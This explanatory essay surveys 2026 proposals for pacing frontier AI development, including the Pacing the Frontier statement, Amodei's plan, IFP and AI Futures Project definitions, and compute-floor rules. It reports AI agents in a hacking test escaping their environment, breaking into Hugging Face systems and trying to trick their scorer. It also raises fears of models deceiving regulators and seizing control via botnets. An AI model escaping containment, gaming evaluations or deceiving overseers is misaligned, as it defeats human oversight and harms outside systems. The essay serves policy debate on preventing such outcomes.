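# Pacing Advanced AI Development: Why Proposals Differ and What Each Would Slow

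## What does it mean to pace AI development?

Pacing AI development means deliberately influencing when more capable AI systems are built. The term spread in July 2026, when more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies signed a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The "frontier" is the most capable AI models in existence, including models used only inside the company that built them. Company heads, researchers and policy groups have since used "pacing" for quite different measures. Some want to limit the chips a company may devote to research, or to stop companies from using their newest models to build the next ones. Others would cap the risk a company may run, hold back releases, or stop all development above a certain level.

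### How a company builds and uses a frontier model

A frontier model in 2026 is typically a large language model, a program that generates text, computer code and instructions to other software. Its abilities come from training, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its output fits a very large body of data. Developers begin with pretraining, which gives the model its general capabilities. This is the slowest and most expensive stage, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). They then train the model on narrower tasks, often using a scoring program or a second model to mark its attempts. Running the finished model, whether for paying customers or the company's own staff, is called inference.

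AI development involves a lot of work besides large training runs. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, divides this work into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and oversee training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. Many experiments are small training runs that test an idea cheaply before the company commits to a large one.

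Safety work covers studying how a model behaves, looking for ways people could misuse it or it might pursue aims nobody intended, and building systems that monitor it while it runs. Some of this work takes a lot of compute (chips and running time), according to *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of draft proposals from AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. A company therefore has to divide its compute among paying customers, safety research and the development of better models, and several of the pacing proposals are about how to divide it.

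For a time, only the company has access to a new model. Anthropic's charts give Claude Mythos Preview two dates, one for when staff gained access and one for its release. Some models are never released. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes OpenAI describing one of its systems as an internal research prototype that it never meant to release. A pacing rule about public release does not cover such a model, although the company may be using it every day.

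### Automated AI research

Staff use new models to build the next model, among other things. Automated AI research, or automated AI R&D, is the use of AI systems to do the engineering and scientific work that produces better AI systems. Anthropic reported that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

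In that test, people fix the goal in advance. Choosing the goal is harder, and researchers call this skill "research taste". To look for it in models, Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour and asked models what they would have done instead. Its best model beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic had selected moments where the researchers chose badly, and another copy of Claude did the judging, so the figures are better evidence of improvement between models than of how models compare with people. Anthropic itself still sees large gaps in judgement.

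Using AI to develop AI might shorten the time between models. Suppose a company needs twelve months to get from one model to the next, with six months of staff work and six months of waiting for chips to finish experiments and training. If an AI makes the staff work four times as fast, that work takes six weeks and the whole interval falls to seven and a half months. The new model may then speed up the work on its own successor. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and in its complete form an AI system designs and trains the next one with no human help. The main reason for doubt is that however fast the staff work becomes, the interval stays at six months or more unless the AI also finds ways to get the same result from fewer chip-hours.

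Anthropic thinks the trend is unlikely to stall, but lists several things that could stall it, including limited chip and energy supply, diminishing returns from scale, and the possibility that good judgement does not come from more training. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, was more cautious when it reviewed the evidence in August 2026. It found good evidence that AI is taking over research tasks, but much less that this is already speeding up AI capabilities. Anthropic's own benchmarks place its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend line, while the independent research group Epoch AI saw no recent speedup as of that month. IFP thinks even full automation might only sustain the present trend. The acceleration that most pacing proposals are meant to manage is therefore still largely a forecast.

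### Slowing, pausing, halting, withholding, preparing

A good deal of confusion comes from running five different things together.

When progress is slowed, companies keep training new models but reach any given capability later than they otherwise would. In a temporary pause, they stop improving their models for a set time, or until a specific preparation is ready, and then resume. AI Futures Project suggests such a pause as a stopgap while a government sets up rules under which training could restart. The pause would cover internal models as well as public ones.

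An indefinite halt has no end date. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely and strong public support for developing it. More than 134,000 people have signed the statement.

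Delaying a public release is a different measure, because the model already exists. Nolan reports that in 2026 OpenAI delayed the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after US officials assessed the model's capabilities. Such a delay limits what customers, including criminals, can do with the model. By itself, it does not prevent the developer from using the model to build the next one, and it may widen the gap between the AI available to the company and the AI available to everyone else.

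The last of the five is preparing to slow down later, without slowing anything now. Governments and companies develop ways to measure progress and check one another's compliance, and perhaps agree on triggers (conditions that would bring a limit into force), so that they could slow down if they chose to.

News coverage sometimes mixes these up. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on frontier models. Scientific American quoted that sentence, but Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause in the same post. Creating the option requires some research money and some new institutions, while a pause would set back every company in the industry by months, so one can easily favour the option and oppose the pause. UA.News likewise put "six-week pause" in its headline when Anthropic postponed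 a single pretraining run that November, though smaller-scale research continued.

### The argument before 2026

In December 2022, Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, was already complaining that people who feared extinction from AI had spent a decade and a half on the technical problem of making it safe and had hardly considered delaying it. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) takes no strong view on whether anyone should attempt any particular measure. It argues that the first guess should be "probably", and that people should consider the whole range of measures before dismissing it.

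She counted three things as slowing down: reducing the overall speed of AI progress, shifting effort from dangerous work to other work, and halting certain kinds of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe. The methods she listed ranged from persuading researchers and funders, to having laboratories agree in advance on precautions for specified situations, to regulating the production and sale of chips.

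Grace answered the claim that nobody can hold back a valuable technology by saying that societies do it all the time. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed half a million people a year worldwide. Human cloning has made almost no progress in any country, though she knew of no treaty against it. These cases show that restraint is common, but they are weaker evidence of what rival states do when each expects a decisive advantage. The closest examples on her list are nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and she adds that these may simply not be useful. She also recorded the objections she kept hearing, all of which came back in 2026: slowing down at home would hand the lead to more reckless developers abroad, worldwide coordination is extremely difficult, and safety research may be most productive just before dangerous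 AI arrives, in which case delay now would achieve little.

Three months after her essay, the argument reached the newspapers. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If they did not agree quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to write shared, independently audited safety protocols. The letter stressed that it was not calling for a pause on AI development in general. It now has more than 31,000 signatures.

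Later that year Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate on pausing AI among forecasters, activists and others. All of them thought the technology dangerous, but according to Scott Alexander's summary, Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, they could not agree on what "pause" meant, whether a pause was possible, or whether it would make matters better or worse.

Nobody could be found to defend the letter's six-month pause, although many of the participants had signed the letter. Companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway, so the pause might change nothing. If it did delay training, chips would keep improving in the meantime, and the companies would all start using the better hardware when the pause ended, so progress would jump instead of being gradual. This stored-up progress is called compute overhang. The careful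 companies would also lose their lead, since they would be the most likely to comply.

The alternatives pulled in different directions:

- A "surgical" pause would come at the last moment before dangerous AI, when researchers have the most informative models to study, and would last nearly as long as the lead over the nearest rival. If China were two years behind, that means just under two years. The trouble is that nobody may recognise the moment or know the size of the lead.
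- A regulatory pause, which David Manheim favoured, would last until governments had set up an agency to vet new frontier models, roughly as the US Food and Drug Administration vets medicines.
- Supporters of a total stop feared AI that could deceive its regulators, or that would be dangerous even inside a test. They faced the problem that training methods and chips keep improving, so that a ban has to reach ever smaller computers as the years go by.
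- Nora Belrose argued for no pause at all. She expected research to move to countries and laboratories that cared less about safety, and safety researchers to lose access to the models they most needed to study.

Manheim wrote afterwards that he was most surprised by how misleading the terms were, with many opponents attacking something supporters were not proposing. He had also come to think that most of the disagreements were about predictions, such as how hard it will be to make AI safe, rather than values.

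### The July 2026 statement

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement of a few sentences published on 28 July 2026, avoids the word "pause". It says that AI could make the future far better, but that this is not guaranteed. It also says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. It is hard to predict how much that would speed up progress, but the signatories see a real risk that capabilities will outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Industry, governments and society may therefore need "the option to buy time". The statement adds that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for deliberately slowing the whole frontier do not yet exist.

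The signatories ask only that the US government support international work on the technical means and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not ask any company to slow down now, and they specify no speed, date or threshold. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

The letter's signatories drew as much attention as its text. Their number reached 1,386, all employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and several of Anthropic's founders. They know more than outsiders about how far the automation of research has gone, but they agreed on very little in writing, and their personal comments already differ on what should come next. IFP observed that the letter gives no specific justification for its claims and that its request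 is general enough to cover many policies.

The signatories were writing just after OpenAI models taking a test of hacking skill escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents were involved over the week of 7 to 13 July. The agents found a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to trick its scorer into accepting the result.

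### Amodei's case for slowing now

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the signatories, went further than the statement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, for two reasons. The first is that since roughly that summer, he writes, AI has been advancing drastically faster, mainly because AI now helps to build AI. IFP's comparison from August shows why outsiders could not take this as established. The second is the Hugging Face break-in. No one was hurt, but he worries that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents, equally out of line with its developers' wishes, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

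He thinks the 2023 pause made little sense because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. He compares studying the alignment of the models of that time (whether they reliably pursue the aims people intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can act on their own, deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn from them how such behaviour arises and how to prevent it. He thinks one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if used well. He is repeating the surgical argument of 2023 and adding that the right moment has come. His argument depends on alignment research making good use of the time, and he is more confident that it would than the evidence in his essay justifies.

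His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
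2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of such an agreement are legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as the parties can verify that everyone is complying.

Pacing in this sense means slowing AI development without halting it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) insists that companies need to slow down but calls stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable.

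### Three definitions

By the autumn of 2026, at least three definitions of pacing were in use. AI Futures Project defines it as "moderating the time at which AIs above a specified capability level are developed", in one country or internationally. IFP finds the word vague and proposes an if-then version. Analysts specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crosses a threshold, policy gives it reasons to move compute and talent elsewhere. Amodei uses the word to mean slowing capability improvements so that risk prevention has time to keep up.

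| | What pacing changes | When it begins | What goes on regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | The date at which AIs above a chosen capability level exist | When models approach levels judged dangerous, though the US could already act today | Service to customers, and safety research |
| IFP | What companies spend compute and talent on | Only once automated research crosses a risk threshold | Wider use of existing AI, new applications, safety research |
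| Amodei | The rate at which companies improve capabilities | Now | Training and technical progress, with time for safeguards and outside checks |

Suppose a company automates most of its research next year and its models begin to improve three times as fast, while outside evaluators agree that its safeguards have kept up. Under AI Futures Project's definition, pacing would mean delaying the next capability level. Under IFP's, there might be nothing to do, since IFP accepts that "paced" research could still advance much faster than it does today, provided it stays below the thresholds. Under Amodei's, what pacing requires would depend on whether the evaluators are right. AI Futures Project itself calls the pace of progress an imperfect proxy for what it cares about, and would ideally limit assessed risk directly.

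### Agendas and platforms

Much of what these groups have published is closer to a research agenda than to a political platform. It lists possible intervention targets (the things a measure could act on, such as chips, research activity, capability or release) and the questions someone would have to settle before choosing among them, without committing supporters to a particular measure. AI Futures Project spent most of a week on its list, calls the proposals tentative and hopes to have one it can endorse in a few months. Several of the proposals depend on practical questions. A rule reserving a share of compute for customers works only if auditors can confirm that the chips are serving customers. A limit on using AI in AI research requires someone to decide which activities count as AI research, and a limit on risk requires assessors whose estimates are credible.

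IFP's report makes 23 firm recommendations for preparation, from a larger budget for the US government's AI testing centre to research on verification. On pacing itself, it mostly poses questions: which research activities a limit should cover, where the freed compute and talent should go, whether the government should have a say in that, and how much time policymakers would have to make decisions if progress stays exponential.

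## Why is there no single pacing program?

People who want to pace AI would slow different things because they expect different futures. The personal comments on *Pacing the Frontier* show some of this range. On the day the statement appeared, 1,134 people had signed it and 70 of them had added a comment.

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take, or whether automated AI research was the right or only thing to pace. Lauren Deason of Meta wanted much more clarity about what pacing the frontier would mean. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, expected deliberate pacing to be extremely difficult and thought it could do more harm than good. He signed because he would rather people plan such an attempt than improvise it in a crisis. Micah Carroll, who works on misaligned AI at OpenAI, signed because the world might soon urgently want an internationally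 coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban. By slowing down, Grace Atwood of Anthropic meant that the industry should put more of its abilities into safety research, not that research and development should go slower.

They also disagreed about who should design the tools. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, would like companies to start voluntarily, before the US government gets involved. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic thinks the risks are too serious for voluntary commitments and wants binding regulation now. An anonymous OpenAI employee had just signed a request to the US government but wanted an effort with no ties to any individual country.

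The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* concluded from comments like these that the signatories did not necessarily agree with one another. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the drafters left the wording ambiguous on purpose, and he approves. Anyone who favoured preparing could sign, whatever they thought about how large the danger is or when to act. As a result, a government cannot learn from the 1,386 signatures which measure to adopt. The comments also don't show how common each view is. By a count that Mowshowitz reprints, the signatories at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made up about 4% of the relevant staff, and only one signatory in sixteen had left a comment.

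### When AI will automate its own research

Three recent forecasts fall between 2027 and 2032, but they are forecasts of different things:

- Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028, according to IFP.
- Members of AI Futures Project have median dates between 2027 and 2030 for what they call an Automated Coder. At that point a company would sooner fire all its human software engineers than give up AI.
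- METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimates with a simple model that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

People who seem to disagree about when advanced AI will arrive may actually disagree about how long takeoff will last. An Automated Coder only has to write software, while AI that beats top experts at virtually all intellectual work also has to outdo the best lawyers, accountants and managers. Someone who thinks takeoff from the first to the second will last sixteen years could, for example, expect the coder in 2029 and the all-round expert in 2045. AI Futures Project expects a much shorter takeoff. In a worked example, it puts the interval at a year and a half, although its members are very unsure of the figure.

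The date when people expect an Automated Coder mainly affects when they think pacing should begin. All of AI Futures Project's members are confident that aggressive pacing would be good once an Automated Coder is roughly here. They disagree about starting today, partly because they expect it at different dates. Some think starting today would clearly be good, while others think it would be neutral or slightly good. An early start adds time before the Automated Coder, but some of that time is taken from takeoff, when more capable models would be available for safety research. A late start may never happen, because AI may pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agrees that the Automated Coder has arrived.

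Forecasters also revise these dates. Three months after publishing its forecasting model, AI Futures Project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had moved his median for the Automated Coder earlier than his previous estimate of late 2029. If a law takes effect on a fixed date, that date could be wrong within a few months, which is one reason to prefer triggers. Someone who expects no such system before the 2040s has good reason to fund better measurement now, and little reason to limit anything.

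### How fast takeoff would be

Once AI does the research, progress might become much faster or continue at roughly today's speed. Fist and Khan, who work at IFP, use Claude Mythos as a reference point because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. They cannot rule out jumps of that size every week or every day. But they say limited chip supply and diminishing returns might prevent such rapid progress, and that skill at problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, may not carry over to messier work.

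Evidence of acceleration has grown since IFP's review in August. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in the autumn. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that help from AI was much of the reason. The August evidence largely lacked outside assessments like this one. However, METR's assessment covers only one company and does not show whether messy work is speeding up too.

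If a jump like Mythos comes once a year, a testing agency can examine each model before the next one arrives, and regulators can address the specific danger it finds. No agency can keep up with weekly jumps, so any limit has to apply to the research that produces them. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the current pace is dangerous, but he thinks faster AI research over the next couple of years could make it so. He therefore wants the option to slow down, but does not want to use it yet.

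### Whether extra time makes AI safer

A slowdown helps only if people can use the extra time. Zachary Kenton, who leads a team at Google working on human oversight of advanced AI, considers oversight a tractable problem that needs more research. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, says safety teams have to sprint every few months to prevent new risks, and he expects them to eventually meet problems they need more time to solve. Amodei objects to comparing AI development to a dice throw with fixed odds, because he thinks the odds depend on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

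Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for many years, has no such confidence. In a critique of the statement that Mowshowitz quotes at length, he asks how security measures would help against machines that improve themselves and are far smarter than their guards. He thinks buying time to deal with such machines means not building them.

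A slowdown of a year or two appeals most to people who think alignment is hard but that foreseeable methods may work. People who think alignment is easy see little to gain from a slowdown, and those who think no foreseeable method will work expect to face the same danger when it ends.

According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman warned in November that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. They proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people, which would be loosened as safeguards improve and people become more capable. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does.

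The Hugging Face break-in changed some minds about pacing. Before it, Mowshowitz thought it premature to force companies to slow down just for the sake of slowing down, although he would have made any company that failed proper safety tests pause its frontier training. Afterwards, he thought OpenAI in particular might have to stop and repair severe misalignment. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz points out that how alarmed anyone should be depends on what they already believed about how hard alignment is and how well companies supervise their models.

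### Which harm to prevent

IFP considers three kinds of severe harm from faster AI research. AI might help people attack in ways that defenders cannot counter in time. Companies might lose control of their models. Or one company might gain great power over everyone else because its private models are so much better than the public ones.

Noah Smith, an economics blogger who published Fist and Khan's essay, is most afraid of the first. He sees a substantial chance that AI will kill most people on Earth within a decade or two by designing viruses. He thinks it may be a secondary question whether a lone nihilist, a doomsday cult or a rogue AI releases the virus. Someone with this fear will care a great deal about public release and open weights (model files that anyone can download and run), because both affect who can get a model that designs viruses.

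A rule on public release would not be enough for people who fear losing control of AI, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face included an unreleased model. People who fear concentrated power may even oppose such a rule. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warns that rules for public models alone could push the most advanced capabilities out of sight, where only a few people could use them. Delaying a release by six months might keep a model that can design viruses from a doomsday cult, but it would also give the developer six more months as the only user.

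Job loss and social upheaval are a fourth concern. IFP omits them from its list because it restricts "serious risks" to acute threats to national security or public safety. AI Futures Project mentions them in a footnote and concentrates on existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future. Other people see them as the main reason to slow down. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post, argues that rapid change will strain institutions that are already fragile. A model that stays inside a company and only helps with its research directly puts few outsiders out of work. The effect on jobs depends on how quickly employers get better AI, and even perfectly aligned AI could disrupt the labour market.

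### How close foreign rivals are

The rival in this debate is nearly always China. AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads in raw capability by about four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if US companies halted, because much of China's progress depends on American algorithms and on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. WPXI reports that Amodei wrote in his November essay that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

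People who accept roughly these figures still draw opposite conclusions. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, does not want the United States to slow down while competitors advance. Michael Thiessen of Google points out that China has said it wants to collaborate on safety. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, wrote on the *Pacing the Frontier* site that pacing works only if it is international. Dean Ball of OpenAI thinks the United States and China would be enough to start. AI Futures Project would start pacing in the United States even without China, because slower American companies would leave Chinese ones less to copy or steal.

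Supporters of pacing disagree mainly because they expect different responses from China. Those who think it would join in see verification as the urgent task. Others expect it to exploit the pause, so they want to restrict its access to chips and American models before they consider slowing American developers.

### How far to trust governments

Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted. He is wary of what any government might do with technology this powerful, and of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to their own advantage. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines complains that many proposals for a slowdown concentrate control of AI. He signed because he expects a mechanism invented in a crisis to be bad.

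Such distrust affects what people want to limit as well as whether they want to act at all. Dawn Song, a vice president for AI research at Meta, dislikes arbitrary thresholds and wants any limit to be based on rigorous measurements of risk. AI Futures Project would also prefer to limit risk, but worries that because risk estimates involve judgement, a government could pressure the assessors to punish a company it disliked, and nobody could prove the bias. A rule that every company must use the same share of its chips to serve customers is much cruder, but it is harder to use against one company.

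Others doubt that society needs encouragement to regulate. Before the present debate, Barnett argued in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that societies generally overregulate technologies, and that he could hardly name one that they clearly underregulate. If he is right, campaigning for more rules will produce too much regulation. IFP shares some of this concern but concludes that preparing a narrow measure in advance might prevent a cruder one. It expects a frightened public to demand action after a serious incident, and fears that unprepared politicians would then choose something crude, such as the ban on AI data centres that some have already proposed.

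### What delay costs

Luke Bennett, a manager at Anthropic, thinks there is nothing to lose from slowing down collectively. IFP thinks a slowdown could mean losing economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases. An OpenAI employee who writes as viemccoy supports coordination now, but promises to fight both a permanent pause and a bureaucracy of "endless unachievable gates".

The benefits lost to a delay depend on what gets delayed. If governments cut the supply of chips, hospitals may wait longer for existing AI as well as for better AI. If they restrict only the use of AI in AI research, companies can continue to sell what they have and build new applications with it. People who expect large benefits from AI therefore have a reason to prefer narrow targets, even when they are as worried about the risks as anyone else. IFP's plan to move chips and staff from risky research to wider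 use of existing models is an attempt to reduce the risks while keeping the benefits.

A company willing to slow down may also refuse to do so first, because it could fall behind its competitors. Anews reports that OpenAI, which paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, cited the competitive disadvantage of that decision as a reason for common standards.

### Seven positions

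The next table covers seven proposals. Most of their proponents hold several of the beliefs above, so the middle column gives only the one that seems most important to each proposal.

| Who | Belief that drives the position | What they would act on |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI may soon automate coding, and a dangerous takeoff could follow within a few years | Shares of compute or AI's role in AI research, and ideally assessed risk |
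| IFP | Automated research may become dangerous, but this is uncertain and delay is costly | Particular kinds of automated research, once they cross a threshold |
| Dario Amodei | Researchers can make AI safe if they have more time, but democracies must stay ahead | The rate of capability improvement, including how soon new models help build their successors |
| Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI | People may lose control of AI that far exceeds their understanding, even if it means well | Capability, in step with developers' ability to monitor it |
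| Dawn Song, Meta | Badly designed limits could do more harm than good | Measured risk, and only if pacing proves necessary |
| Brandon Houghton, OpenAI | Rules for public models alone would hide and concentrate power | Private development as well as public models |
| Nate Soares, MIRI | Safeguards will not hold against self-improving superintelligence | The building of superintelligence itself |

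### One adviser, one belief at a time

A hypothetical adviser to a US senator may recommend one measure. She expects an Automated Coder in 2028 and a takeoff of eighteen months. She thinks alignment is hard but that researchers make progress when they have capable models to study. She fears loss of control most, believes China is a year behind, trusts auditors to apply a clear rule, and thinks the country can tolerate a year's delay. She would probably recommend a limit on AI's role in AI research, such as a research-model lag, because it would slow the takeoff she worries about and let customers keep the models they have.

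Now change one of her beliefs and leave the others as they were:

- She expects automated research in 2045. She would limit nothing yet, and would spend money on measurement and verification so that a later government could set a sensible trigger.
- She expects takeoff to last fifteen years. A research-model lag would then achieve little, and she would test each new model for specific dangers and set limits on capability.
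- She decides that no foreseeable method can align superintelligence. An extra year no longer helps, so she would look for an international halt.
- She fears engineered viruses most. She would concentrate on release, open weights and biological skills. She would also be suspicious of a compute floor for customers, because it could put more of the dangerous capability into circulation.
- She fears job loss most. A compute floor for customers again looks bad, since it would push companies to sell more AI labour. She would try to slow the rate at which employers adopt new models.
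- She learns that China is two months behind and unwilling to talk. She would begin with chip exports, theft and distillation, and put off limits on American companies.
- She stops trusting the government. She would choose a fixed percentage that applies to every company, or an agreement among the companies, over anything that depends on an official's judgement.
- She comes to think that a year's delay would cost a great many lives. She would adopt a rule that does nothing until a threshold is crossed, and would put the freed chips to work on medicine and other applications.

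A pacing advocate's estimate of when advanced AI will arrive mostly affects when she acts. Her views on alignment and on which harm would be worst affect what she acts on, and can lead her to oppose a measure she had favored. Two people who both want pacing can therefore compare timelines at length and still disagree about compute floors.

### When shared beliefs are not enough

Even complete agreement on the facts would not produce a single program. Suppose two people agree that a year's delay would cut the chance of human extinction from 10% to 9%, but would postpone cures that could have saved five million people. With eight billion people alive, the lower risk would save an expected 80 million lives, sixteen times as many as the delay would lose. Someone who simply adds up expected deaths will choose the delay, but another person may think it wrong to withhold help from people who are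 certainly ill to guard against a disaster that will probably not happen.

People also differ in how much risk they will accept. Soares writes that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation, and that engineers who disagreed this way about a bridge would close it immediately. He thinks even the lower range is reason enough to stop. Many people who accept an estimate in that range still build AI, because they value the benefits more or think others will build it anyway.

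People can also agree on the danger and disagree about who has the right to set the pace. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wants democratic processes to decide, and would start by making companies tell the public more about how they train AI and use it internally. Prakash Murugesan of Meta would leave safety rules to a group of scientists, engineers and government leaders accountable to the public.

People with opposed beliefs can also support the same measure. AI Futures Project points out that a research-model lag has larger effects if takeoff is fast, so sceptics about recursive self-improvement may accept it because they expect it to change little. IFP hopes thresholds will appeal both to people who expect AI to cross them within two years, who would get a limit in time, and to people who expect AI never to cross them, who would give up nothing. Sawyer and Carroll, who disagree about whether pacing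 would help, could both sign a request to prepare for it.

These bargains are fragile, however. A research-model lag would hamper research even if takeoff never comes, since engineers would have to use older models while better ones went unused or served customers. If AI does cross a threshold, the sceptic who agreed to it may say that the test was badly designed. Agreement is most reliable on steps that are useful on both views, such as better measurement or protection against the theft of weights.

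Amodei and AI Futures Project both want to limit AI's role in AI research, but for different reasons. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve its successors, so that human researchers have time to examine it. AI Futures Project suggests nine months, because it wants to lengthen takeoff itself. A government that adopted the shorter wait would not get the longer takeoff that AI Futures Project wants.

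### What a measure could act on

AI Futures Project separates the target of a measure from the way it works (a minimum, a maximum, a tax or a ban), from the authority behind it, and from the people who check compliance. This avoids some confusion, because a company agreement and a federal law may have the same target. Most of the proposals act on one or more of these:

- Chips and data centres: how much computing power exists and who may build or buy it.
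- Shares of compute: how much of a company's computing power goes to customers, safety research and the development of better models.
- Research methods and their publication: which experiments companies may run, and whether they must share the results with competitors.
- AI's role in AI research: which models, if any, may help to build the next ones.
- Capability: how able a model may become before its developer has matching safeguards.
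- Internal use: what a company may do with a model that nobody outside has yet.
- Public release and open weights: who may use a finished model, and whether anyone may download it and keep it.
- Assessed risk: how high a probability of catastrophe a company may incur, by whatever route.
- Rivals' access: whether competitors can buy the chips, steal the weights or distil the models. A statement of Anthropic's position that the programmer Simon Willison quotes calls for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, while denying that the company ever wanted to ban open weights.

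## What would limits on computing power slow?

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to count. Only a few firms can make the most advanced ones, and frontier companies keep thousands of them in data centers that use a great deal of electricity. Ideas and code are much easier to hide. Companies also need chips at every stage of development, and if AI systems take over the research, they will run on chips too.

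*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that outsiders can detect compute and that cloud providers can tell training from inference. Telling safety research from capability research is harder, because both use the same chips and many projects involve some of each. Much of the detail in the proposals is meant to get around this problem.

### Serving customers only

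The simplest option on AI Futures Project's list is a temporary pause in which companies must use all their compute for inference for outside customers. They could keep selling their existing models, and any chips without customers would sit idle. Because no chips could be used for training or experiments, nobody would have to decide which experiments were acceptable.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project post questions whether existing law allows such an order. No US statute explicitly mentions compute allocation or frontier training runs. The government would probably need to use an emergency economic powers act, which the Supreme Court has recently read narrowly, or the Defense Production Act. According to the commenter, nobody has ever used these laws to pace a technology.

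The pause also has gaps. A company that expected it could generate a large stock of training data beforehand and train on it afterwards. Its engineers could keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models. Taken literally, the rule would stop any safety research that needs compute. AI Futures Project would like to allow such research, but someone would then have to decide what counts as safety research.

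### Floors for customers and safety research

A compute floor is a minimum share of a company's compute for a given use. AI Futures Project's second option combines two floors, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research. The remaining 5% would have to cover training, experiments and any AI systems that work on capability research. Gan assumes that a company left to itself puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety and 45% into serving customers. Starting from that split, the floors would shift compute from capability research to both customers and safety research.

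A 25% safety floor would be a large change. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of the company's research compute in one week of 2026. In 2023, OpenAI promised to use 20% of the compute it had secured by then for aligning superintelligence, over four years.

An auditor would struggle to enforce such a floor by judging the purpose of each experiment, because the company knows far more about its experiments. AI Futures Project would instead have auditors check that the company has published the work. A company that used chips counted toward the floor for capability research would have little reason to do so, since it would pay the whole cost and then give competitors the benefit by publishing the results. A company could also meet the floor by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits.

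However, requiring companies to publish all their code could make the research less useful. Companies may keep their newest methods out of safety experiments, and would then learn less about the systems they really use. As a compromise, AI Futures Project would require them to publish all their results, and their code with a few approved exceptions, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Researchers could ask to withhold more. The auditors would see everything and insist that companies publish any advance in capability.

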